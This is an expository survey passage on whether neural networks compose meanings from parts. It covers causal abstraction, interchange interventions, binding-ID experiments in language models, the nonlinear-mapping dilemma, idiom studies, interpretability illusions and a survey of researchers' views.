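An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm under a fixed mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several versions of this relation. The strictest version assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of units in the network. A looser version allows any reversible transformation of each layer before units are assigned. Researchers usually test this looser version only with values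 that real inputs produce.

### Reading a concept and removing it

Erasing a part is another way to test whether a network uses it. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned several of Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts into tests of image networks. They invented 18 words, each naming a combination of layout, shape and outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on other images, and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from each network's output vector.

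The networks did well on the first three tests. They named about 98% of pictures correctly when the pictures differed only in the relevant attributes. Probes for an attribute such as "vertical" also worked on classes that were not in their training data, with about 75% accuracy even when each attribute had appeared in only one training class. When Lovering and Pavlick erased one attribute from the output vector, probes could no longer detect it but could usually still detect the others.

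The fourth test checked whether the classifier relied on the erased information. A "dax" and a "slup" differ only in layout, so erasing layout should leave the classifier guessing between them, and its accuracy on layout should fall to chance (33%). Accuracy stayed far above chance in all five networks, so the classifier could evidently use directions other than the one a probe reads.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how such a mismatch could arise. Imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's own vector:

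t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for some feature, the new vectors can contain that feature along v or along Av. If a probe picks up Av but later layers mostly use v, erasing Av would have little effect on the output. This example is hypothetical, but similar duplication would explain the result for the image networks.

The erasure method may also be at fault. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each attribute, and removing more directions damaged all the attributes together. They also looked for signs that the networks built classes from attributes over several layers. As expected, attributes became readable before classes did. But if the networks built classes this way, one that misclassified ovals as rectangles should also have labeled a "dax" as a "blick", the word for the same arrangement of rectangles. The errors on individual pictures showed little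 of this pattern before the last layer.

Researchers who erase a state or remove a subnetwork can mainly predict that the network will perform worse, which many kinds of damage could cause. If they replace the state instead, they can predict a particular new answer, which damage is much less likely to produce by accident.

### How language models keep track of who lives where

The most extensive replacement experiments concern binding, which means keeping track of which things belong together. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in.

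Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the hidden states for one country with states from a different text. They kept the later states fixed, so the new country could affect the answer only through its own position. If Italy replaces France, the model should output that Alice lives in Rome and that Bob still lives in Bangkok. The results matched this prediction. When they altered the position information to make the two countries appear to have swapped places, the answers barely changed. The model was therefore not matching people to countries by their positions in the text.

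Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a tag, called a binding ID vector, to each name and country. Alice and France get the first tag, and Bob and Thailand get the second. Suppose the vectors for France and Thailand are (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the tags are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The countries' states are then (5, 1) and (2, 4). Adding (−1, 1) to the first state and (1, −1) to the second gives (4, 2) and (3, 3), which swaps the two countries' tags.

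To find the difference between the tags, the researchers averaged the model's states for the first country and for the second country over 500 samples, then subtracted one average from the other. They did the same for names. If the proposal is right, swapping the countries' tags should make the model give Bob's city for Alice and Alice's for Bob, and swapping the names' tags as well should restore the correct answers.

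| Tags exchanged | Correct for first person | Correct for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is especially convincing because two harmful changes would not normally cancel out. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also worked outside the task they came from. In texts about three people and their countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing. This is evidence that the tags are general, though the transfer was far from complete. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

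A tag marks that Alice and France go together but contains no information about either. Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as encoding information by reference instead of by value. When a question requires it, the model can find the country whose tag matches Alice's, so it doesn't need a single vector for the fact that Alice lives in Paris.

### Longer lists

Most early work on binding used lists of two or three pairs. Researchers concluded that models find an answer by its position in the list, for instance by matching the question to the second pair and retrieving the second answer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this explanation on longer lists in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

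The inputs were designed so that different explanations predicted different answers. In the base text of one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenter replaces the hidden state at the end of the base question with the one from the end of the source question.

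| What the replaced state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair, second | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer, pie | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

With 20 groups of items, position controlled the answer when the relevant group was at the beginning or end of the list. When the group was in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The model often chose a neighbouring group instead, or relied on the name or the pointer.

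To test whether the state already contained the word "pie" or only a pointer to it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source answer to "cod", a word that did not occur in the base text. Replacing the state at the layer they had been studying did not make the model answer "cod". This is the expected result if the state held a pointer, because the base text had no "cod" to point to. Replacing the state one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so the model had evidently retrieved the word by then.

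Researchers combined the three mechanisms in a formula and compared its predicted probabilities with those of a Gemma model after parts inside it were replaced. The average similarity was 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all the answers as equally likely. An algorithm that matches a network in a small experiment can therefore poorly describe what the network does with slightly larger inputs.

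Later studies have looked for the same information in other places and in texts where the facts change. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates order from word identity inside the queries and keys that attention heads match. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a circuit that updates the contents of boxes after a single exchange. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds that models do not necessarily keep a running record of every box and tend to gather the relevant information when asked about a particular one.

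### Two small networks in detail

Researchers can trace a computation more completely in a small network they have trained themselves. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to run short programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant assignments, and end by asking for z. The network has to follow the chain from z to q to b to 8. Each program had 17 lines, and the chains had up to four steps. The network could not have stored an answer for every possible program, and after training on 450,000 of them it got more than 99.9% of new ones right.

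Wu and colleagues traced the number through the network by running each program a second time with a different starting value, such as b = 3 instead of b = 8. They copied one hidden state at a time from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed from 8 to 3. In most programs, the position where copying changed the answer moved along the chain, from the line that defines b to the line that defines q and so on, until it reached the queried variable at around layer 10. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which is good evidence that the network reuses some of its components.

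The same network also had a shortcut. Early in training, its accuracy jumped from 12% to 56%, largely because it had learned to give the number on the first line. When the answer was on the first line, the trained network often still sent that number straight to the end of the program, without following the chain. It had learned a general method but kept the shortcut. A test that used only programs with the answer on the first line could have missed the general method.

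Wu and colleagues then looked for separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. They used linear classifiers to choose 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names. Exchanging only the number directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, compared with 87.08% for only the name directions. The network evidently separates the two kinds of information well enough for an experimenter to change one without the other.

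*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) studied an even smaller transformer, with two layers for reading the input and two for writing the output. Its task was to apply a newly defined operation to newly defined symbols. For example, the input might define A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and show that "A S D" becomes "pink red". S therefore reverses the order, so "B S A" should become "red blue". The network correctly answered 98% of 2,000 test problems, whose combinations of definitions had not occurred in training.

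Tang and colleagues traced how it does this:

1. In the definitions, "red" picks up the label "third", because A is the third item in the question "B S A". "Blue" picks up "first".
2. In the worked example, "pink" picks up "third", because D is third in "A S D". The "red" that follows it picks up "first".
3. To write the first colour, the network reads the label on the first colour of the worked example, which is "third".
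4. It then looks for the defined colour with the same label and finds "red". For the second colour, the label is "first", which leads to "blue".

To test this account, the researchers swapped the position information for A and B at the start of the path that labels the colours, and held the other side of the match fixed. The attention head that selects the output colour switched from "red" to "blue", as the account predicts. They did not show that the model's overall output changes correctly, because several heads do similar work and would all have to change together.

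This is some of the clearest evidence for compositional processing in a trained transformer. The network has representations of the parts, the replacement shows that it uses them, and the same matching procedure works for new definitions. But the network learned only this task, which had just six colours and nine symbols. Showing similar processing in a large language model would require separate evidence, particularly for ordinary phrases, whose meanings are rarely just a rearrangement of the meanings of their words.

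### A mapping that can match anything

Distributed alignment search adjusts a mapping until replacements succeed. If the mapping is powerful enough, it can produce the success by itself. Suppose an engineer fills a four-row table network with arbitrary vectors, and an experimenter pairs each vector with a code:

| Sentence | Stored vector | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sleeps | (4, 9) | (1, 1) |
| Ann sings | (7, 0) | (1, 2) |
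| Bill sleeps | (6, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Bill sings | (5, 8) | (2, 2) |

The first number of each code stands for the name and the second for the predicate. Replacing the first number in the code for "Ann sleeps" with the one from "Bill sings" changes the code from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which converts back to (6, 3), the vector for "Bill sleeps". The network has no representation of a name, but every such replacement works perfectly because the experimenter put the names into the mapping. A linear mapping could not make every replacement exact, because the four vectors do not form a parallelogram.

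Sutter and colleagues proved a far more general result. If the mapping may take any form, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
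- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept. Nikolaou and colleagues' result makes the second plausible for transformers, although the third can fail in some language models. The proof relies on the mapping being largely unrestricted. Since each hidden state identifies its input, a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from the state. After a replacement, the mapping has to convert the new combination of variables back into a hidden state, and it can be constructed so that this state leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

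The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical text introduced Juana and Kristi and continued "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word was "Juana". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a powerful nonlinear mapping, however, models of every size reached an interchange-intervention accuracy at or near 100%, even with random weights. With a linear mapping, the largest model's accuracy rose during training, roughly in line with its ability to do the task.

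A similar result appeared in a small network that judged whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Linear mappings worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer kept its judgements about the two pairs separate there. With a nonlinear mapping, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex mapping still scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

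Zadrozny's construction raises the same problem for meanings. A theorist who can choose meanings freely can build the answers into them. Interventions alone do not solve this problem, because an unrestricted mapping can also contain the answers to the interventions.

Allowing only linear mappings would be a reasonable remedy if networks always stored information linearly, but there is evidence that they sometimes do not. Linear mappings may also learn part of the task themselves, since in some of the experiments they scored higher on it than the network did. Researchers could also report how accuracy increases with the complexity of the mapping, as some do for probes, but there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity is too much.

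Testing on new material is a more useful restriction. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names, not a general way to read their order. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses the same restriction in a binding experiment, estimating the tags from half of the entities and applying them to the other half.

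*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the explanation with the shortest description that still reproduces each component's behaviour closely enough. This would rule out a mapping that amounts to a long list of answers. The paper also requires enough detail to reconstruct what the component does, because "a mathematical function" is a valid but useless description of any component. But the shortest description can describe the wrong process. The original 100-row table performs no addition, but its rows came from a network that adds, so its shortest description is 20 word vectors and an instruction to add them.

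The objection is serious for methods that search for a mapping, but it affects the other experiments much less. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced entire hidden states without using a mapping. Tang and colleagues exchanged position information that the network itself had supplied. Feng and Steinhardt obtained their tags by averaging, not by searching for vectors that would change the answer, and some of those tags worked in other tasks.

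### A table with an address

Even a perfect replacement experiment that uses no mapping leaves a narrower problem, because the network with 100 dedicated units would also pass it. That network works like a grid of stored sentence vectors, in which the name's vector selects the row and the predicate's vector selects the column. Replacing the name only selects another row, where the right answer is already stored.

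The experiment can't distinguish the two networks because the algorithm specifies only that the result depends on a name and a predicate, not how it depends on them. Replacing one name with another always produces one of the 100 ordinary sentences, and both networks already have the right vector for each of them. The replacement does show where the network keeps the name and that later stages use it. But it reveals no more about how the name and predicate combine than running the network on "Bill sleeps" would.

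Language models may contain something similar. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) uses texts that give several entities several attributes. When the experimenters moved a hidden state along two directions, the model's answer stayed the same within a region and switched at its boundary. The regions formed a grid, with one cell for each combination of an entity and a relation.

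A grid is a sensible solution for that task, because the meanings of "Alice" and "lives in" don't determine that the answer is Paris. The model has to store the fact when it reads the text and retrieve it later. The binding experiments are strong evidence that models have reusable representations of entities and use them, but they reveal little about how a model combines "gas" and "lamp", because their tasks don't require it to combine meanings in that way.

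A grid of stored answers cannot explain the results of Wu and colleagues or Tang and colleagues, because they tested their networks on new problems. Both networks still rely heavily on lookup. Tang and colleagues' network looks up the colour of one symbol at a time and takes the order of the colours from the worked example, whereas the grid looks up the complete answer.

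## Experiments that separate the two hypotheses

Most experiments replace hidden states or test a network on new problems, but not both, so their results fit more than one account of how the network reaches the whole. The hypothesis that it composes the whole from part representations competes with the hypothesis that it reaches the whole in some other way. There are two other ways to consider, and a network might also use different methods for different phrases:

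- Stored combinations: the network keeps a separate answer for each combination, although it may use the parts to find the right one.
- Direct processing: a general shortcut leads from the input to the result without the intermediate value that a step-by-step solution needs.
- Composition: the network forms a state for each part and applies the same operation to many combinations of parts.
- Mixture: the network composes some types of phrase and retrieves others, such as idioms.

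| Account | Co-variation | Removing a component that produces wholes | Order of computation | Swapping a part | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored combinations | Can be exact | One combination fails, unless several depend on the same component | Parts may appear first, or never | Works if the parts select the answer | Fail |
| Direct processing | Often strong | Many fail together | The answer appears without the intermediate value | Swapping the intermediate value changes little | Can succeed |
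| Composition | Strong if the operation is simple | Many fail together | Parts appear before the whole | Works | Succeed |
| Mixture | Depends on the phrase | Some phrases fail together, others singly | Depends on the phrase | Depends on the phrase | New ordinary phrases succeed, new idioms fail |

### Why the tests work in pairs

No single test in the table can exclude both rivals to composition. Stored combinations can produce the same results as composition on co-variation, order and swapping, and direct processing can do so on co-variation, removal and held-out combinations. Two tests together can exclude both rivals if each test excludes a different one.

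If the two tests use different phrases, however, a network could pass the swapping test on phrases it has stored and handle new phrases by a shortcut. A better experiment runs both tests at once, with a swap that creates a held-out combination.

Suppose several small networks have learned the nine-sentence language without "Cora swims". The base sentence is "Ann swims" and the source is "Cora sleeps", both familiar. The experimenter replaces Ann's vector, (1, 2), with Cora's, (2, 5). The combining network returns (2, 5) + (1, 1) = (3, 6), the correct vector for a sentence it has never processed. A network with dedicated units has only eight of them, and none responds to this pair. The network that adds and subtracts whole sentences can work out "Cora swims" when it receives that sentence as input, but it has no name vector to replace.

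Running the network normally on "Cora swims" provides a control. If the network cannot handle the sentence as ordinary input, the swap will probably fail too, and the experimenter learns nothing more from it. If the network handles it, the experimenter can check whether the swap produced the same hidden states as the normal run.

The location of the swap also matters. In a left-to-right model, replacing the first word's hidden states at every layer is the same as typing a different word, so the result must match the normal run. It is more informative to take the state for "Cora" from another context, such as the end of a longer sentence, and insert it at a single middle layer. If this works, the model has a representation of Cora that it can reuse.

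Zhang and colleagues came close to this design when they moved intermediate states between questions in a network trained on facts they had invented. Made-up compounds such as "zoodough" are the safer choice for a commercial language model.

A successful swap of this kind doesn't show how the network handles familiar phrases. It might add vectors for the held-out phrase "Cora swims" but look up the familiar phrase "Ann sleeps". To find out, an experimenter can remove a component that the network needs for held-out phrases and then test familiar ones. If the network fails on both groups, they probably depend on the same operation. If it fails only on the held-out phrases, it has probably stored the familiar ones.

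### How much a result counts

A result is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the network composes) / P(result if it stores combinations)

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose strong co-variation has a probability of 0.95 under either hypothesis. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so finding co-variation favours neither. Finding it in a thousand more phrases would not help, because each result would also have a ratio of one. Now suppose a swap that creates a held-out combination has a 0.9 chance of succeeding if the network composes and a 0.1 chance if it stores. Success would then favour composition by nine to one.

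The updated odds of composition are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of nine, someone who starts at odds of one to four, a 20% chance of composition, moves to nine to four, or about 69%. Any amount of co-variation would leave the same person at 20%.

A test can be better at confirming a hypothesis than at refuting it. If technical problems caused the swap to fail in half of the networks that compose, a success would still favour composition by five to one (0.5 / 0.1), but a failure would favour storage by less than two to one (0.9 / 0.5).

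Two successful tests, each with a likelihood ratio of nine, give a combined ratio of 81 only if the tests are independent under each hypothesis. If both swaps rely on the same faulty mapping, the second success was likely once the first had succeeded, so it adds almost no evidence.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

To estimate probabilities like 0.9 and 0.1, which theory alone cannot supply, researchers can run a test on networks whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that produces such networks by turning a readable program into transformer weights.

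Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and use only a small portion of their activations. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known algorithms, 85 of which came from compiled programs. They started from an existing method that matches network components to program steps. During training, the method swaps the matched components and penalises the network whenever its output differs from the program's.

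Networks trained this way passed every swap in validation, yet components outside the intended algorithm still affected their output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function 3x + 2. A network might have one unit that holds 3x, another that holds x and a third that holds −x, and add them all to 2. When x is 4, it returns 12 + 4 − 4 + 2 = 14. If an experimenter replaces the first unit's value with its value for x = 5, the output is 17, which matches the algorithm. But doing the same to the second unit gives 15, although the algorithm has no such unit.

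Gupta and colleagues solved this by also swapping the unmatched components during training and penalising any change in the output. In the resulting networks, swapping those components had little effect, but setting them to zero did have an effect. This may mean that the networks do not follow the intended algorithms perfectly, or that setting components to zero is an unreliable test.

Researchers can also use networks with known algorithms to test interpretability methods. On 16 of these networks, a method that removes connections one at a time found the true components significantly more often than one that learns a mask, the general approach that Lepori and colleagues used. An earlier comparison found no clear difference, but it relied mostly on algorithms that researchers had worked out by hand and might have gotten wrong.

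In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over 30 measures of whether an explanation is valid. They used ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a computer chip and a compiled transformer. They also built six small cases, each pairing a correct explanation with a subtly broken one. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the usual score for swaps, detected only two of the six broken explanations. The only measures that detected all six also disturbed the variables the explanation treated as irrelevant.

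The evidence for this extra check comes mainly from the six small cases, because most of the larger systems had no such variables to disturb. The check also does not solve the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, since an experimenter can still pass it by choosing a sufficiently complicated mapping.

Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to catch an explanation that is only occasionally wrong. Their compiled transformer ranks the numbers in a list, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. This happened less often in longer lists, and the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the list's length. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of inputs, the number of interventions needed to catch it is roughly proportional to 1/p.

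Under the mixture account, the number of random tests needed to find an idiom depends on how rare idioms are. Suppose a network adds vectors for 90 sentences and has dedicated units for 10 idioms. The chance of missing every idiom in n random tests, sampled with replacement, is 0.9ⁿ, so 29 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one phrase in a thousand is an idiom, the same chance requires about 3,000 tests.

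Neither benchmark compares a network that stores its answers with one that reaches the same answers by combining parts. Such pairs would be easy to build for the 100-sentence language. An engineer could train 20 small networks to add word vectors and 20 to use dedicated units, hold out the same sentences from all of them, and run every test on both groups. If the swap succeeded in 18 of the first group and 2 of the second, the 0.9 and 0.1 would be measured rather than invented, although the rates might differ in a large language model.

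### Idioms as a contrast

Researchers can make this comparison in existing large language models by using idioms. The meaning of "kick the bucket" does not follow from its words, so a model has to learn it as a unit, whereas it could work out the meaning of "kick the container" from the parts. A test that gives the same result for both phrases probably cannot distinguish stored meanings from composed ones.

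Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied idioms in the language model Gemma 2-2B by replacing words in them with near-synonyms. "That was a piece of cake" means that something was easy, but "That was a slice of cake" does not. By layer 4, the hidden state at the end of the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the one for "That was easy", while the similarity for the altered versions stayed below about 0.45.

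Gomes then replaced as many internal signals as possible with those from an altered version, keeping only the ones the model needed for the figurative meaning. Attention between the idiom's words mattered in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged over the next few layers. Some attention heads were active for many idioms, but each idiom used its own direction in the queries and keys.

This pattern resembles a table whose entries share a retrieval mechanism. Removing one of those heads could damage many idioms at once even though the model stores each one separately, as when a nutrient fails in Davies's grid of memory cells. The method would also miss a general composing operation that treats "piece" and "slice" the same way, because it finds only the components that treat them differently.

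Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 idioms that also have a plausible literal meaning. They gave a small Llama 3 model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and compared the probabilities of figurative continuations, such as "old", with those of literal ones, such as "angry". They then replaced components' activations at the idiom's position with average values, one component at a time.

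Disabling attention in layer 1 lowered the total probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. The same change had much less effect on paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so". Copying the activations of the most important components from the idiom into the literal paraphrase raised the figurative score by 0.17 on average, though the effect varied widely. Copying the activations of randomly chosen components had almost no effect.

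The literal meaning remained. Information that passed through the next word, "because", favoured the figurative meaning in the middle layers, while a more direct route to the end of the sentence mostly carried the literal one. The early layers still retrieved some of the figurative meaning even when an earlier sentence made clear that someone was literally kicking a container.

The mixture account therefore needs to allow for retrieval and composition within a single phrase, as well as a division between types of phrase. A model can have both a retrieved and a literal meaning for the same phrase and use context to select one. A familiar compound such as "gas lamp" might also have both a stored and a composed meaning, but these would be much harder to tell apart because they agree.

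Researchers could test whether a model retrieves or composes familiar ordinary phrases by comparing them with idioms and with new phrases that have the same grammar. If disabling the early layers impaired the model's processing of "gas lamp" as selectively as its processing of "kick the bucket", the model would probably be retrieving both. If the effect on "gas lamp" resembled the effect on a new compound, composition would be more likely.

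Measuring how much the whole changes is not enough for such a comparison. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026) uses this measure to estimate how far the words of an idiom contribute separately to its meaning. In "spill the beans", "spill" corresponds roughly to revealing and "beans" to a secret. The paper's hypothesis is that changing one word will have a weaker or less systematic effect on the sentence's representation if the idiom cannot be divided in this way. But changing a word can also destroy the idiom, as when "piece of cake" becomes "slice of cake", and that may change the representation a lot even if the original word had no separate meaning in the idiom.

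### Interventions that mislead

Removing a component may have no effect because another one takes over. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that some components of language models normally do little but become active when an earlier component stops working. If the combining network had a backup table that it used only when the addition failed, removing the adder would not change its output on any familiar sentence, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network never adds. Holding later components at their original values during the removal prevents them from compensating.

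Redundancy can also make it hard to identify a single mechanism. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares six automatic methods for finding the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to predict "Mary" rather than "John". One method found a set of components that scored 0.894 when researchers swapped activations and a perfect 1.000 when they switched off everything else. Yet none of the set's top attention heads belong to the circuit that researchers generally accept for this task. The method may have found an alternative route or an artefact, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

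An intervention can also create a state that the network never reaches in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across a wide range of methods. It is sometimes harmless. For example, if a number in a hidden state is always 0 and later layers ignore it, changing it to 7 makes no difference. But if a unit that has no effect at 0 alters the output at 7, the experimenter has activated a process that the network does not normally use. Both altered states are equally far from a natural one, so distance alone cannot identify the harmful changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

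*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a swap can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route the network does not normally use. Its smallest example is a network that returns its input x. The three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first has a weight of 0 and the second always has a value of 0.

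With a base input of 2 and a source input of 6, the hidden states are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). Swapping only the first unit gives (6, 0, 2), and the output is still 2. Swapping only the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both states. Swapping the states' values along a single direction that weights the first two units equally gives (4, 2, 2), because the difference in the first unit also moves the second from 0 to 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, which is what a successful swap should produce, even though the third unit, which carries the number to the output, still holds 2.

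Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with "Mary" and "John". They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction that makes swaps succeed, and measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each swap removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What the experimenters swapped | One multi-layer perceptron | Main hidden state |
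|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The direction had a large effect in the perceptron, although swapping the whole perceptron did not. Removing the ignored part eliminated most of the direction's effect there, but the effect survived in the main hidden state. Both comparisons are useful checks for any search that optimises a direction. Researchers dispute how often the illusion occurs in practice.

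Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, so an edit can also activate a pathway the model does not normally use. This can explain why Hase and colleagues found that fact editing works in layers that do not store the fact.

Errors like these lower the likelihood ratio. In the invented example, if unused routes made the swap succeed in 45% of networks that store combinations, instead of 10%, a successful swap would favour composition by only two to one.

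### What researchers accept as sufficient

McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, surveyed researchers who had published on compositionality in machine learning. The survey defined a model's behaviour as compositional if the model gives a correct output for a whole input whenever it gives correct outputs for the input's parts, by themselves or in other combinations. Of the 79 respondents, 81% accepted this as a working definition.

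Respondents disagreed about how to test for compositional behaviour, though 53% thought that current behavioural tests were enough to establish whether a model is capable of it. Many on both sides shared reservations, for example that performance on artificial tasks may not reflect performance in realistic settings. Several added that a model which achieved this behaviour by memorising a dataset would be of little interest.

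Opinion about representations was clearer. In the survey, 82% said that current methods for analysing them, such as probes and interpretable approximations, could not identify the mechanisms behind compositional behaviour. This was the survey's closest question to one about co-variation, and most specialists evidently did not consider such evidence sufficient. The survey also found that 74% thought researchers can evaluate compositional behaviour without finding interpretable parts in a model's representations. The two answers are consistent because the definition concerns only behaviour.

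The respondents disagreed on whether circuit analysis and causal interventions are enough to identify the mechanisms, and on whether researchers must show that a model uses interpretable parts as expected. Two groups that made up about a quarter of the respondents generally thought researchers must show this.

Vegner and colleagues criticise the definition because it leaves out the training data. Without knowing which parts appeared in training, and in which contexts, nobody can tell whether a model is recombining them or repeating what it has seen. McCurdy and colleagues deliberately left out learning so that the definition would cover both familiar and new inputs, but they agree that generalisation to new inputs is the central research question.

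The answers date from late 2022. In mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, McCurdy and colleagues invited 65 of the respondents to revise them. Fifteen replied, and five of them changed at least one answer.
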